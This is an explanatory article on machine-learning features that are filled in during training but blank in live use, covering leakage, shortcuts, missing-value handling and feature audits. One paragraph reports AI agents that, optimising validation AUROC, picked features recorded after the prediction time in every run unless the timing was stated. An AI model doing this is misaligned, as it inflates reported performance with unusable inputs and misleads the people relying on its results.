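# Features that are filled in during training and empty in live use: how models come to depend on them, and how to find and fix it

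## What it means for a feature to be present in training and absent in use

A supervised machine-learning model learns from past cases with known outcomes and then predicts the outcomes of new ones. The past cases usually come from a database, which by the time of export often holds more information about each case than anyone had when the case began. A model can come to rely on that extra information and then do well on old cases but worse on new ones, where the information does not exist yet or does not reach the model.

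Suppose a company wants a model that flags the few support tickets that need escalation to a senior engineer as they come in. Its analysts export last year's tickets as a table, one row per ticket, with columns for the message text, the product, the customer's plan, the number of earlier tickets, and `reviewer_tag`. Staff fill in this tag after reading the ticket, with values such as "billing", "outage", or "looks serious". A final column records whether the desk escalated the ticket.

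Each input column is a *feature*, and the escalation column, which the model predicts, is the *label*. The analysts set aside a random fifth of the rows as a *held-out test* and fit the model to the rest, the *training data*. *Live use*, which engineers also call serving or production, begins when the model first receives real tickets. *Prediction time* is when the model must give its answer, which here is as soon as a ticket arrives.

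At that second nobody has read the ticket, so `reviewer_tag` is blank on every live ticket, though it has a value in every row of the table. We call a feature like this an *unpopulated feature*: it has values in training but is empty, or always has the same value, in live use.

Whether a feature belongs in the model depends on the prediction time as much as on the feature. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a suite for auditing clinical prediction models, labels each feature as available if its timestamp is no later than the prediction time and unavailable otherwise. One of its tasks is to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. Laboratory values from the first day are available by then, but length of stay and laboratory values from the whole stay are not. Similarly, `reviewer_tag` would be a valid input if the support desk ran its model an hour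 after the first review instead of on arrival.

### Shortcuts and leakage

Two established terms, *shortcut* and *leakage*, cover most of this subject, and they overlap. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of actual use. A shortcut feature is the input on which such a rule depends. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage, the older term, as bringing in information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) says that what is legitimate depends on the prediction time, the target population and the intended use. Its plainest example is a treatment code entered after the outcome, which cannot help to predict that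 outcome.

`reviewer_tag` is a case of leakage because of where its information came from, and it is also a shortcut because the rule based on it fails outside the training data.

The word leakage also covers mistakes that have nothing to do with blank columns. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five of them. In four, the analyst uses the whole table, including test rows, to rescale values, fill gaps, choose features or replace categories with label averages. In the fifth, copies of test rows end up in the training data. An analyst can avoid all five by removing duplicates and splitting the table first, but `reviewer_tag` will still be in both the training and test data. Accordingly, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give illegitimate features their own category. They leave it undivided because judging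 whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular task.

A formal version comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, who study models that predict which optimization algorithm will do best on a given problem. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part, and they compare the distribution of cases in training with the distribution in deployment. Two conditions have to hold:

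- In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks.
- In deployment, it carries no such information. For anyone who already knows the core part, the spurious part leaves the odds of each label where they were.

A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. If *c* is the core part, *s* the spurious part and *y* the label, the first condition is that P(*y* | *c*, *s*) differs from P(*y* | *c*) in training for at least some values, and the second is that the two are equal in deployment.

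In the ticket table, *s* is the tag and *c* is everything else. Among tickets with similar text from similar customers, the desk escalated those tagged "looks serious" more often, so the first condition holds. In live use every tag is blank, so a blank tag gives no information about a ticket, and P(*y* | *c*, *s* = blank) equals P(*y* | *c*) whatever the labels turn out to be.

A constant feature therefore meets the second condition automatically, so it is the extreme case of the definition. Other spurious features still vary in live use, and showing that the variation is no longer informative takes an argument or an experiment. For a constant feature, counting the distinct values is enough. The feature does have to be constant across all live cases, though. If reopened tickets arrive with their old tags, a blank tag distinguishes new tickets from reopened ones, and that difference could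 well be related to escalation. Even a constant blank can do damage, because the model still uses it to compute a prediction. The amount of damage depends on how heavily the model relies on the tag and on what value the software substitutes for the missing one.

### How a column comes to be blank

**Someone writes the value after the outcome.** Suppose the ticket table also had a `resolution_code`, which the desk enters when it closes a ticket. No live ticket has one when it arrives. Diagnosis codes for hospital billing likewise become final only after discharge, yet *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* finds published models that use an admission's codes to predict what will happen during that admission. For a model that predicts death in hospital, one such code is brain death. The documentation of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two hospital datasets that researchers use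 for such models, warns against using the codes this way. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, the first models performed implausibly well because two administrative variables dated from after the outcome.

Sometimes the problem comes from how the analysts cut the records, even though no single column appears to be filled in late. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes sepsis training sets in which positive cases run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while negative cases run to the end of the stay. Events typical of the days before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then mark a case as negative.

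**The value is written by someone who knows or suspects the label.** This is how `reviewer_tag` arises, and it is harder to catch because the tag comes before the label. If a reviewer writes "looks serious" on Monday and the desk escalates on Tuesday, an analyst who drops only the columns written after the escalation will keep the tag. The analyst has to compare the time each column was written with the time of prediction.

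Annotation-like features are common in medical records. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* calls them "clinician-initiated" data, meaning test orders, prescriptions, referrals and other entries that reflect a doctor's decisions. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics well before anyone records the diagnosis, so the order already reflects that suspicion.

Images can carry annotations too. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a documentation page on dataset problems, describes frames from military-style sensors with the operator's display burned into them. Aiming marks and range readouts tend to appear once an operator has already fixed on a target, so a model can learn to find the marks. They are absent from imagery from a system without that display. Skin photographs raise a similar concern. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical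 Close-Up Images* cites earlier work in which a classifier rated several benign moles as more dangerous when there were skin markings beside them. It also mentions, as a theoretical possibility, that doctors are more likely to outline suspicious-looking lesions.

**The value is recorded in time but never reaches the live model.** The customer's plan is in the company's billing database long before the ticket arrives. If nobody connects that database to the live system, the plan field will be blank, like the tag.

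The plan is a legitimate input, so this is not leakage in the sense of Kaufman and colleagues, and a timestamp audit would not flag it. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) sets out a strict protocol for predicting student outcomes, in which the analyst cuts off every data source at the prediction time before computing anything from it, but acknowledges that the protocol does not by itself solve every form of deployment mismatch. Engineers class the remaining problem as *training-serving skew*, which *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines as a discrepancy between the feature values a model saw in training and those it sees in production. This broad definition covers values that arrive stale, values that two pieces of code compute differently, and values that never arrive.

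The best-known case is probably from Google's app store, Google Play. In *TFX*, Modi, Koo and colleagues (2017) report that the Google Play team compared one day's live logs with the same day's training data and found a few features that were always present in the training data and always missing from the live logs. Removing the mismatch raised the rate of app installs from the store's main landing page by 2% in a live experiment. Pinterest's engineers found a similar problem in an advertising model, according to a February 2026 post that EngGist reproduces. Several influential families of features were in the training logs but had never entered the pipeline that built the live model's inputs.

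A feature can also be absent in live use for only some items. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose live model draws on a separate data source that runs hours behind, so features are missing or stale for certain types of item. This and two other mismatches produced a 5–12% gap between the model's error measure in training and in live use.

A feature can have more than one of these histories. For example, a discharge code arrives late and comes from someone who knows how the admission ended. The distinction still matters because better engineering could make the customer's plan available at prediction time, but not the tag.

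### Why a random held-out split cannot reveal it

The analysts' held-out rows come from the same export as the training rows, with tags filled in by the same reviewers at the same stage. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts escalation *for tickets that a reviewer has already tagged*, and the company has no use for that number. A larger test set only estimates it more precisely, and cross-validation, which repeats the split many times and averages the scores, still estimates the same number. The plan column has the same problem, because neither the training rows nor the held-out rows passed through the live system.

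As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, number of white pixels, and position. Testing on similar pictures can't show which rule the network learned. For the same reason, a held-out score can't show whether a model has learned from the text of the tickets or from the tags. Tanaka and colleagues found the same problem in their own field, where a model that scored high on ordinary test data lost most of that score on data where the shortcut no longer worked.

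Splitting the data more carefully does not help much. The documentation of *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage, includes a demonstration in which the analyst adds a feature computed from the label and leaves the split by subject unchanged. The score rises, so the feature must be responsible. Splitting by date has the same weakness. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticized a model of new hypertension cases whose developers had tested it on unseen data from the following year, which is normally good practice. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the model's inputs included drugs for high blood pressure. Those prescriptions also appear in the following year's records, so testing on that year would not expose the leak.

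Worse, choosing models by held-out score creates pressure to use such features, whoever does the choosing. Bao and colleagues ran a simple procedure that builds a model by adding the features that most improve its AUROC on validation data. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The procedure picked features from after the prediction time, and AI agents given the same job often did too. In runs from September 2026, agents using DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6-astra each chose such a feature in ten runs out of ten, but in none out of ten once their instructions stated that the prediction happens at admission. A Claude model avoided these features under both sets of instructions.

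Occasionally a score is so good that an analyst gets suspicious, as with the student dropout models. But the analyst has to judge what score is plausible, and a tag that improves the score only modestly looks like a good feature.

### Drift, and shortcuts that stay visible

A feature that is filled in during training but empty in live use lowers accuracy from the first live ticket. This leaves no good early period to compare against, and a monitoring system that uses the first live week as its baseline will treat the blank column as normal. People often blame the disappointing launch on *drift*, the gradual movement of the world away from the training data. Under drift, the model gets worse slowly, as the company releases a new product or customers start to describe their problems differently, and the held-out test was a fair estimate when the analysts ran it.

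Felipe Almeida, in an engineering guide from the bank Nubank, separates checking that features work properly when they are first deployed from monitoring for mismatches that appear later. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a feature that worked for a year can go blank overnight when a supporting service fails, though that tends to look like a sudden change rather than a gradual one.

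Other shortcuts remain present in live use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate gave reasonably good predictions, but the model performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. The tokens keep appearing in live scans, so at the original hospitals the model may appear to perform well for years.

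Marks left by treatment fall in between. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that one classifier for the condition reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Some live patients will have drains, so the feature still varies, but it is missing for patients not yet treated, who most need the diagnosis. Similarly, the feature for the blood-pressure drugs is empty for a new patient with no prescriptions, while for a patient already on the drugs, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, predicting hypertension is trivial. Counting blanks in the live data would expose `reviewer_tag` within minutes but would not reveal the problem with the metal token.

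## What a model learns from such a feature, and what happens when it goes blank

The ticket model is simple enough to work through by hand. Reduce `reviewer_tag` to one yes-or-no column that records whether a reviewer wrote "looks serious". Suppose the desk escalates 10% of tickets, and that reviewers had put the tag on 90% of the tickets it went on to escalate and on 1% of the rest. For 10,000 past tickets that gives:

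| | "Looks serious" | No such tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not escalated | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The desk escalated 91% of the tagged tickets (900 of 990) and 1.1% of the others (100 of 9,010). A model with the tag as its only input would learn those two rates.

The model's AUROC on held-out tickets follows from the same table. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random escalated ticket above a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. With probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, only the escalated ticket has the tag, and the model ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, both have it or neither does, and the pair is tied. The AUROC is therefore 0.891 + 0.054 = 0.945, and most teams would be happy to launch a model with that score. In live use no ticket has a tag, so every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5.

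### A blank that counts as a "no"

The real model also has the text. Bayes' rule combines the text with the tag by multiplying the odds of escalation that the text implies by the ratio of the tag's frequency among escalated tickets to its frequency among the rest. This calculation assumes that tag and text are independent given the label. Among escalated tickets, alarming and calm messages must be equally likely to carry the tag, and the same must be true among tickets the desk did not escalate.

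A tag then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the absence of a tag multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101. The usual way of turning categories into yes-or-no columns records a blank as "no", so every live ticket gets the second multiplier. If a message's text alone implies a 50% chance of escalation, its odds fall from 1 to 0.101, and the model returns about 9%. If the text implies 90%, the model returns about 48%. A desk that flags tickets scoring above 50% will now flag only those whose text alone implies more than about 91%.

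The tickets stay in the same order because the model multiplies all their odds by the same number. The live AUROC is therefore that of the text alone, and only the level of the scores is wrong. An engineer who knew the cause could multiply the odds by 9.9 (in a logistic regression, add 2.29 to the intercept) and recover exactly the probabilities that the text supports. This adjustment would not restore the information in the tag, or the combined model's offline score of at least 0.945.

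*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) names the two probabilities. The *missingness-unconditional* probability is the chance of the outcome given the recorded values. The *missingness-conditional* probability also takes into account which values are missing. In the paper's example, a model predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to report their medication, so injury is more likely when the answer is missing. If the absence of a "looks serious" tag counts as a missing value, the ticket's unconditional probability in the training data is 50% and its conditional probability is 9%. In live use the tag's absence carries no information about the outcome, so both probabilities are 50%, but the model still returns 9%.

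Some methods for handling missing data reproduce this error. Catoire and colleagues discuss one that fits a separate submodel to each pattern of missing values. Given enough data, it predicts the conditional probability correctly whatever the reason for the gaps, but only for new cases from the same distribution as the training cases. A submodel for untagged tickets would correctly learn from the training data that the desk rarely escalates them. In live use, where every ticket is untagged, that submodel would be applied to all of them.

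### When the order of the tickets changes too

The independence assumption made the effect in this case milder, but it is hard to believe because reviewers base the tag on the text. Suppose reviewers tag 99% of escalated tickets that plainly describe an outage, 50% of escalated tickets with vague wording, and 1% of ordinary tickets of either kind. (If about four-fifths of escalated tickets are plain, the overall rate is still close to 90%.) A missing tag on a plain outage report is then very strong evidence against escalation, because it multiplies the odds of escalation by 0.01/0.99. On a vague message, it multiplies them by only 0.5/0.99.

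The text of a plain outage report might imply a score of 80%, and the text of a vague message 20%. When the tags are blank, a model that has learned these patterns scores the report at 4% and the vague message at 11%, so the vague message goes to the senior engineer first. The engineer's correction factor of 9.9 raises the scores to 29% and 56%, but the vague message still ranks above the outage report.

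A linear model cannot represent a tag whose meaning depends on the wording, but it has its own way of going wrong. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied cases in which the features and the label keep the same underlying relationship between training and live use, and only the pattern of missing values changes. One of their examples has two features and a numerical label:

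- *X*₁ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
- *X*₂ = *aX*₁ + *ν*₂
- *Y* = *bX*₁ + *cX*₂ + *ν*_Y

Here *ν*₂ and *ν*_Y are further independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Both features are present in training, but in live use *X*₁ is always missing and the software enters a zero.

With *a* = −3, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, linear regression finds the true weights given enough data and predicts 3*X*₁ + *X*₂. Its training error is then *ν*_Y, which has a mean square of 1. When *X*₁ goes to zero, the prediction becomes *X*₂.

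The trained model has a mean squared error of 10. Its error is *Y* − *X*₂ = 3*X*₁ + *ν*_Y. The two terms are independent, so their mean squares, 9 and 1, add.

Always guessing the average of *Y* gives a mean squared error of 2. Substituting *X*₂ = −3*X*₁ + *ν*₂ into the formula for *Y* cancels the *X*₁ terms and leaves *Y* = *ν*₂ + *ν*_Y, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2.

**The best predictor from *X*₂ alone has a mean squared error of 1.9.** Its slope is the covariance of *X*₂ and *Y* divided by the variance of *X*₂. The covariance is 1, because *X*₂ and *Y* share only *ν*₂, and the variance of *X*₂ is 9 + 1 = 10. The slope is therefore 0.1, and the error is the variance of *Y* minus the part that *X*₂ explains, or 2 − 1²/10 = 1.9.

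So the trained model's error is five times that of a constant prediction, because most of *X*₂ comes from *X*₁. In training, the weight of 3 on *X*₁ cancelled that part of *X*₂ and left the useful part, *ν*₂. Without *X*₁, the part that was cancelled goes straight into the prediction. Zhou and colleagues show that the damage has no upper limit. When *a* = −*b*/*c*, the trained model's error is *b*² + 1 and the variance of *Y* is *c*² + 1. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, these are 101 and 2. Replacing the zero with the average of *X*₁, a common default, changes nothing because that average is zero.

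This example is easy to fix, though. The live score is *X*₂ and the best prediction is 0.1*X*₂, so anyone who compares live scores with outcomes can find the factor of 0.1 and rescale. Rescaling is no longer enough if *Y* also depends, with a weight of 1, on an independent feature *X*₃ that has variance 1 and is present in both training and live use. The live model then returns *X*₂ + *X*₃, whereas the best linear predictor is 0.1*X*₂ + *X*₃, and no single factor can shrink the *X*₂ term without also shrinking the *X*₃ term.

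| Mean squared error in live use | *X*₂ only | *X*₂ and *X*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, *X*₁ set to zero | 10 | 10 |
| Always guessing the average | 2 | 3 |
| Trained model after the best possible rescaling | 1.9 | 2.64 |
| Best linear predictor from the live features | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The 2.64 comes from the same formula as before. The score has variance 11 and its covariance with *Y* is 2, so rescaling reduces the variance of 3 to 3 − 4/11, or about 2.64. If all the noises are normally distributed, no curve fitted to the score does better, however flexible it is. The weights on the remaining features are wrong relative to one another, and only a new fit can change them.

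### Why an extra column for missingness does not help here

A zero can mean "no" or "unknown", and a model cannot tell which without more information. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the records of a regional healthcare provider, which marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public data put the region's true rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many of the blanks presumably belonged to people who got the vaccine at a pharmacy or a stadium. If the provider started asking about vaccination on its intake form, the recorded vaccination rate would jump with no change in anyone's health.

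The standard remedy is a *missingness indicator*, an extra input that records whether the value is present. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding indicators reduces a change in missingness to *covariate shift*, in which some kinds of input become more or less common but the probability of each label given the full input stays the same. A model that has learned that probability correctly needs no adjustment, at least for the kinds of input that occurred in training.

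The proof assumes that whether a value goes missing depends on nothing, or only on features that are always present. The joint probability of a label and an input, including the missing-value indicators, is then the chance of that pattern of gaps multiplied by a factor that comes from the underlying relationship between features and label. Only the chance of the pattern differs between training and live use. Dividing the joint probability by its sum over all labels gives the probability of the label given the input. The chance of the pattern cancels in this division, so the result is the same in both settings.

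The support desk can fail to benefit from this in two ways, depending on its habits. If reviewers leave the field empty unless a ticket worries them, blanks in the training data depend on the label. The field is blank for 10% of escalated tickets and 99% of the rest, so the probability of the pattern of blanks no longer cancels out. The indicator then duplicates the tag, and the multiplier of 0.101 returns in live use.

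If reviewers fill in the field on every ticket, as in the table the analysts exported, the condition about the label holds, but the training data contain no blank tags. The probability of escalation given a blank tag is then undefined, because the model has no data to estimate it from. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the condition that both settings share the same range of inputs.

Gradient descent changes each weight in small steps. For an input that feeds straight into the score, each step is proportional to the current error times the input's value. If the feature is always filled in during training, an indicator that equals 1 for "missing" is 0 in every training row, so its weight never changes. In a logistic regression that starts from zero, the indicator therefore has no effect when it becomes 1 at launch. In a neural network, which starts from random weights, it adds a random amount.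 Coding the indicator as 1 for "recorded" doesn't solve the problem. That column is 1 in every training row, so it duplicates the intercept, and training can split the constant part of the score between the two in any proportion. At launch the column drops to 0, and every score loses that column's share.

A related method penalizes a model for using features that are likely to be missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) develops such models and acknowledges the same limit. The penalty is based on gaps in the training data, but a variable that is always present there may be missing at test time. `reviewer_tag` has no gaps in training, so the model would not be penalized for using it.

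### Why the model neglects what it could have used instead

In practice, a strong feature often keeps a model from learning the weaker ones properly, so the model may not learn to use the text as well as the data allow, as we have assumed so far that it does.

One reason is the size of the gradient steps. At the start of training, the model gives every ticket roughly the base rate of 10%, so its error on an escalated ticket is about 0.9. Once it has learned the tag, it gives a tagged ticket 91%, and the error on an escalated one falls to 0.09. As a result, 900 of the 1,000 escalated tickets now push the text weights only a tenth as hard. Under the independence assumption, a logistic regression trained for long enough would still reach the right text weights, because the best text weights are the same with or without the tag. But if the analysts stop training early, as they often do to avoid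 overfitting, the text weights will still be too small. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work by Pezeshki and colleagues on the general problem, in which a model trained to minimize the usual classification loss learns some predictive features and misses others.

Redundancy is another reason, and it applies even to a perfect fit. In a second example from Zhou and colleagues, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are identical copies of one signal. In training, the first copy is nearly always missing and the second nearly always present; in live use, the reverse is true. The best linear model for the training data puts almost all its weight on the second copy. Its live error approaches that of guessing the average, even though the first copy is now present in nearly every row and contains everything the model needs. To the extent that a reviewer's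 tag repeats what is in the message, the message is like the first copy.

Hermann and colleagues add a third reason, a feature's *availability*, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They distinguish this from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. To vary the two independently, they built artificial datasets in which each input was a list of 100 numbers containing two hidden features. The core feature indicated the label correctly 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was usually less reliable, but they amplified it so that it took up more of the input. They then compared each trained model's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

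With enough amplification, neural networks relied more on the less reliable feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. It was slight in linear models, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. For a simplified two-layer case, the team also proved that availability does not bias linear networks, while networks of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) rely more on the more available of two equally predictive features.

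They found the same tendency in photographs. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background tends to match the type of bird, they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background did not match fell sharply, much more than an optimal classifier's would. Removing patches of the background, or its color, restored some of the accuracy.

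None of these experiments involved a column that goes blank, but the lesson applies fairly directly. The evidence in a support ticket is scattered over hundreds of words, while the tag is a single clean column and is also more predictive. Hermann and colleagues had to set availability against predictivity to show that availability matters, whereas here both give the model a reason to rely on `reviewer_tag`.

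Other evidence on the order of learning is more mixed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also measured higher availability for shortcuts than for true labels, on Waterbirds and on CelebA's celebrity portraits, and infers that the network learns shortcuts faster. It further concludes that shortcuts dominate the network's output, but the differences behind this conclusion are small. On Waterbirds, the predictions matched the shortcut about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%.

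Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked when a network learns a shortcut and when it learns the core feature. They colored handwritten digits so that red or green matched the label (low digit or high digit) in 90% of cases. The network learned the color, which was the shortcut, quickly and the shape of the digit only later. Color also accounted for more of the variation in the raw images than shape did (25% against 17%), and their theory links high variation to early learning. The theory models each training example as a player in a game, with a choice of two strategies, pushing the network toward the shortcut or toward the core feature. Examples switch to whichever strategy is reducing their loss faster.

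Li and colleagues also prove that training on the whole dataset at every step settles on the shortcut, while training on small random batches, as most people do with neural networks, settles on the core feature. The small-batch result is not safe to rely on here, because the proof assumes that separate sets of neurons handle the two features and that the core feature determines the label perfectly. Under the second assumption, the shortcut eventually stops helping to reduce the loss. But the text of a ticket does not determine whether the desk will escalate it, so the tag keeps reducing the loss however well the model learns the text, and small batches do not push the model to stop using it. Li and colleagues also warn that if a network moves far enough toward the shortcut early in training, this may be very hard to reverse.

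A network that has an easy shortcut can fail to learn a harder feature at all. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows this in a study of *machine unlearning*, the attempt to remove the influence of some training examples without retraining from scratch. The dataset has an easy shortcut that always indicates the label and a harder feature, the product of two inputs. In most of the data, the product agrees with the label. In a small remaining group, it has the opposite sign and a larger scale, so the two groups' contributions cancel over the whole dataset. A small network trained on all the data learns the shortcut and never represents the product. If the small group is removed, however tiny it is, a network trained from scratch comes to rely on the product, and the shortcut's influence fades to almost nothing.

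The parallel is loose, because Dolgova and colleagues delete rows, while the support desk would delete a column. Also, the product carries no usable signal in their full dataset, so the first network has nothing useful to learn from it. They did find a similar pattern in a less contrived setting. After they removed 20% of the training images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, an image classifier trained from scratch on the rest lacked some of the features learned from the full set and had some new ones.

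A model trained without the tag may learn text features that a model trained with it never had. Blanking out the tag in the second model is therefore a poor guide to how well the first could do. The same gap appeared in the example with *X*₁ and *X*₂, where the error was 10 with the feature blanked out and 1.9 for a model trained without it.

### What different kinds of model do with a blank

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so somebody has to choose a number to replace a blank. In the ticket example, a logistic regression gives the tag a weight of about 6.79 on the log-odds scale, which is the natural log of the ratio between the multipliers 90 and 0.101. Filling in 0 turns the 50% ticket into a 9% ticket, as before. Filling in the tag's training average, 0.099, gives about 17%. Leaving the text's probability unchanged would take a value of about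 0.34, which isn't a natural default and which nobody would guess.

When a tag has several possible values, analysts often give every value except one its own yes-or-no column. Zeros in all of those columns indicate the remaining value, called the reference category. A blank tag also produces all zeros, so if the reference category is "billing", the model treats every live ticket as a billing question.

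A decision tree puts a ticket through a series of tests, each of which sends it left or right, until it reaches a group of similar training tickets. A blank has to go somewhere at each test, and the programs differ in how they decide:

- XGBoost, a popular program that combines many trees, gives every test a *default direction*. According to *XGBoost* (2016), it learns the better direction from the training rows with missing values. If there were none, both directions fit equally well, and the choice is an accident of the implementation. It can also treat the many zeros in yes-or-no columns as missing entries, in which case a blank tag and a plain "no" are the same thing to it.
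- The Python library behind scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* page likewise follows the direction it learned in training. If the feature was never blank in training, it sends the blank to whichever side received more training rows.
- The R package rpart looks for a stand-in. As *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) explains, it searches for another feature whose test divides the rows in nearly the same way, called a *surrogate split*, and uses that one when the first is missing. It gives up on surrogates once they do worse than sending every blank to the larger side.

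For the ticket model, scikit-learn's rule sends every live ticket to the "no tag" side, since 90.1% of training tickets went there. In a developers' discussion on GitHub, one participant objected that the rule may bias predictions toward the larger class, for example when training data has 1,000 cases of one class and 10 of the other. Surrogate splits look more promising because they automatically use a weaker substitute and don't need blanks in the training data. But a surrogate has to beat the rule of always choosing the larger side, which already agrees with the tag on 90.1% of training tickets, and a test on the message's wording may well fall short of that.

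The "no tag" branch does more harm than just giving a live ticket a low starting score, because the tree learned everything below that point from untagged tickets. Only 100 of the 1,000 escalated tickets in the table are in that branch, and they are the ones that did not look serious to a reviewer. The 900 obvious cases shaped the other branch, which no live ticket enters. A live ticket about a plain outage is therefore scored by a part of the tree that learned from few escalated tickets like it.

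*Trinary Decision Trees for handling missing data* (2023) presents a decision tree designed with this situation in mind. It outperformed other methods when values were missing purely at random, especially when they were missing only outside the training data. It did worse than other methods when the fact that a value was missing carried information about the outcome.

Neural networks, like linear models, need a number in place of the blank, but in a neural network the effect of that number depends on the other inputs. For example, a ReLU unit might compute max(0, *t* + 2*g* − 2), where *t* is the strength of the alarming language in a ticket and *g* is 1 if the ticket has the tag and 0 otherwise. For a tagged ticket with *t* = 1.5, the unit outputs 1.5. With the tag blank, it outputs 0 for that ticket and every other ticket with *t* below 2, so the blank also removes part of the network's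 response to the text. Blanks can also cause problems in networks that store a learned list of numbers for each category. If the engineers reserve an entry for "unknown" and no training row uses it, that entry still holds its random starting values at launch.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three families on artificial data. In training, *X*₁ was missing in 90% of rows and *X*₂ in 10%, and in live use the rates were reversed. They divided each model's squared error by the variance of the label, so a score of 1 is about as good as guessing the average. The figures in brackets are for the same kind of model trained on live data.

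| | Two identical features | One feature partly echoes the other |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.26 (0.18) | 1.10 (0.21) |
| XGBoost | 0.17 (0.17) | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Neural network | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.32 (0.20) |

The linear model did worse than guessing on both datasets, while the flexible models' performance barely dropped on the first and dropped considerably on the second. Each feature was missing in some training rows and present in others, so XGBoost and the neural network could learn to use one copy when the other was absent. The team also derives a correction to the linear weights for features that are missing only part of the time. `reviewer_tag` has a value in every training row, so no model is trained on rows without it, and these results don't show that a flexible model would be safe.

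## Auditing when and by whom each feature is written

An analyst can often catch a feature like `reviewer_tag` before training a model by finding out who writes each column and when. The audit starts with the prediction time, because the analyst needs it to judge whether a column is written too late. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to fix the prediction time first and then check, for every candidate feature, whether anyone knew its value by then. A team that chooses features first may be tempted to move the prediction time later to keep its best ones.

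For the ticket model, which runs as soon as a ticket arrives, the result might look like this:

| Feature | Who writes it | When the database stores it | What changes it later | Usable on arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | Customer | On arrival | The customer's replies | Yes, first message only |
| Customer's plan | Billing system | Before arrival | Upgrades and cancellations | Yes, as it stood on arrival |
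| Number of earlier tickets | Export script | At export | Every new ticket | Yes, after a recount |
| `reviewer_tag` | Support staff | After the first reading | Corrections by staff | No |
| `resolution_code` | Support desk | On closing the ticket | Reopening the ticket | No |

The count of earlier tickets is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the export script counts every other ticket the customer has sent, the number includes tickets that came after this one, and a serious outage tends to produce several. The column then leaks information about the label, which you wouldn't guess from its name. The plan has a similar problem if customers tend to cancel after a bad week, because the export shows their current plan.

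### Rebuilding each row as it stood

After deleting the two unusable columns, the analyst still has to rebuild the training table to correct values that changed after the prediction time. If a ticket arrived at time *t*, each cell in its row gets the latest value the database had stored at or before *t*, or stays blank if there was none. For example, if a customer was on the basic plan in March and upgraded in June, their ticket from May gets "basic", whatever the billing system shows today.

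Even if the analyst forgets to delete `reviewer_tag`, this rule leaves it blank in every row, so the model has nothing to learn from it. The rule also fixes the held-out test, because the test rows go through the same process and lose their tags. It does not help when a value never reaches the live model, a problem that only a comparison with live data will reveal.

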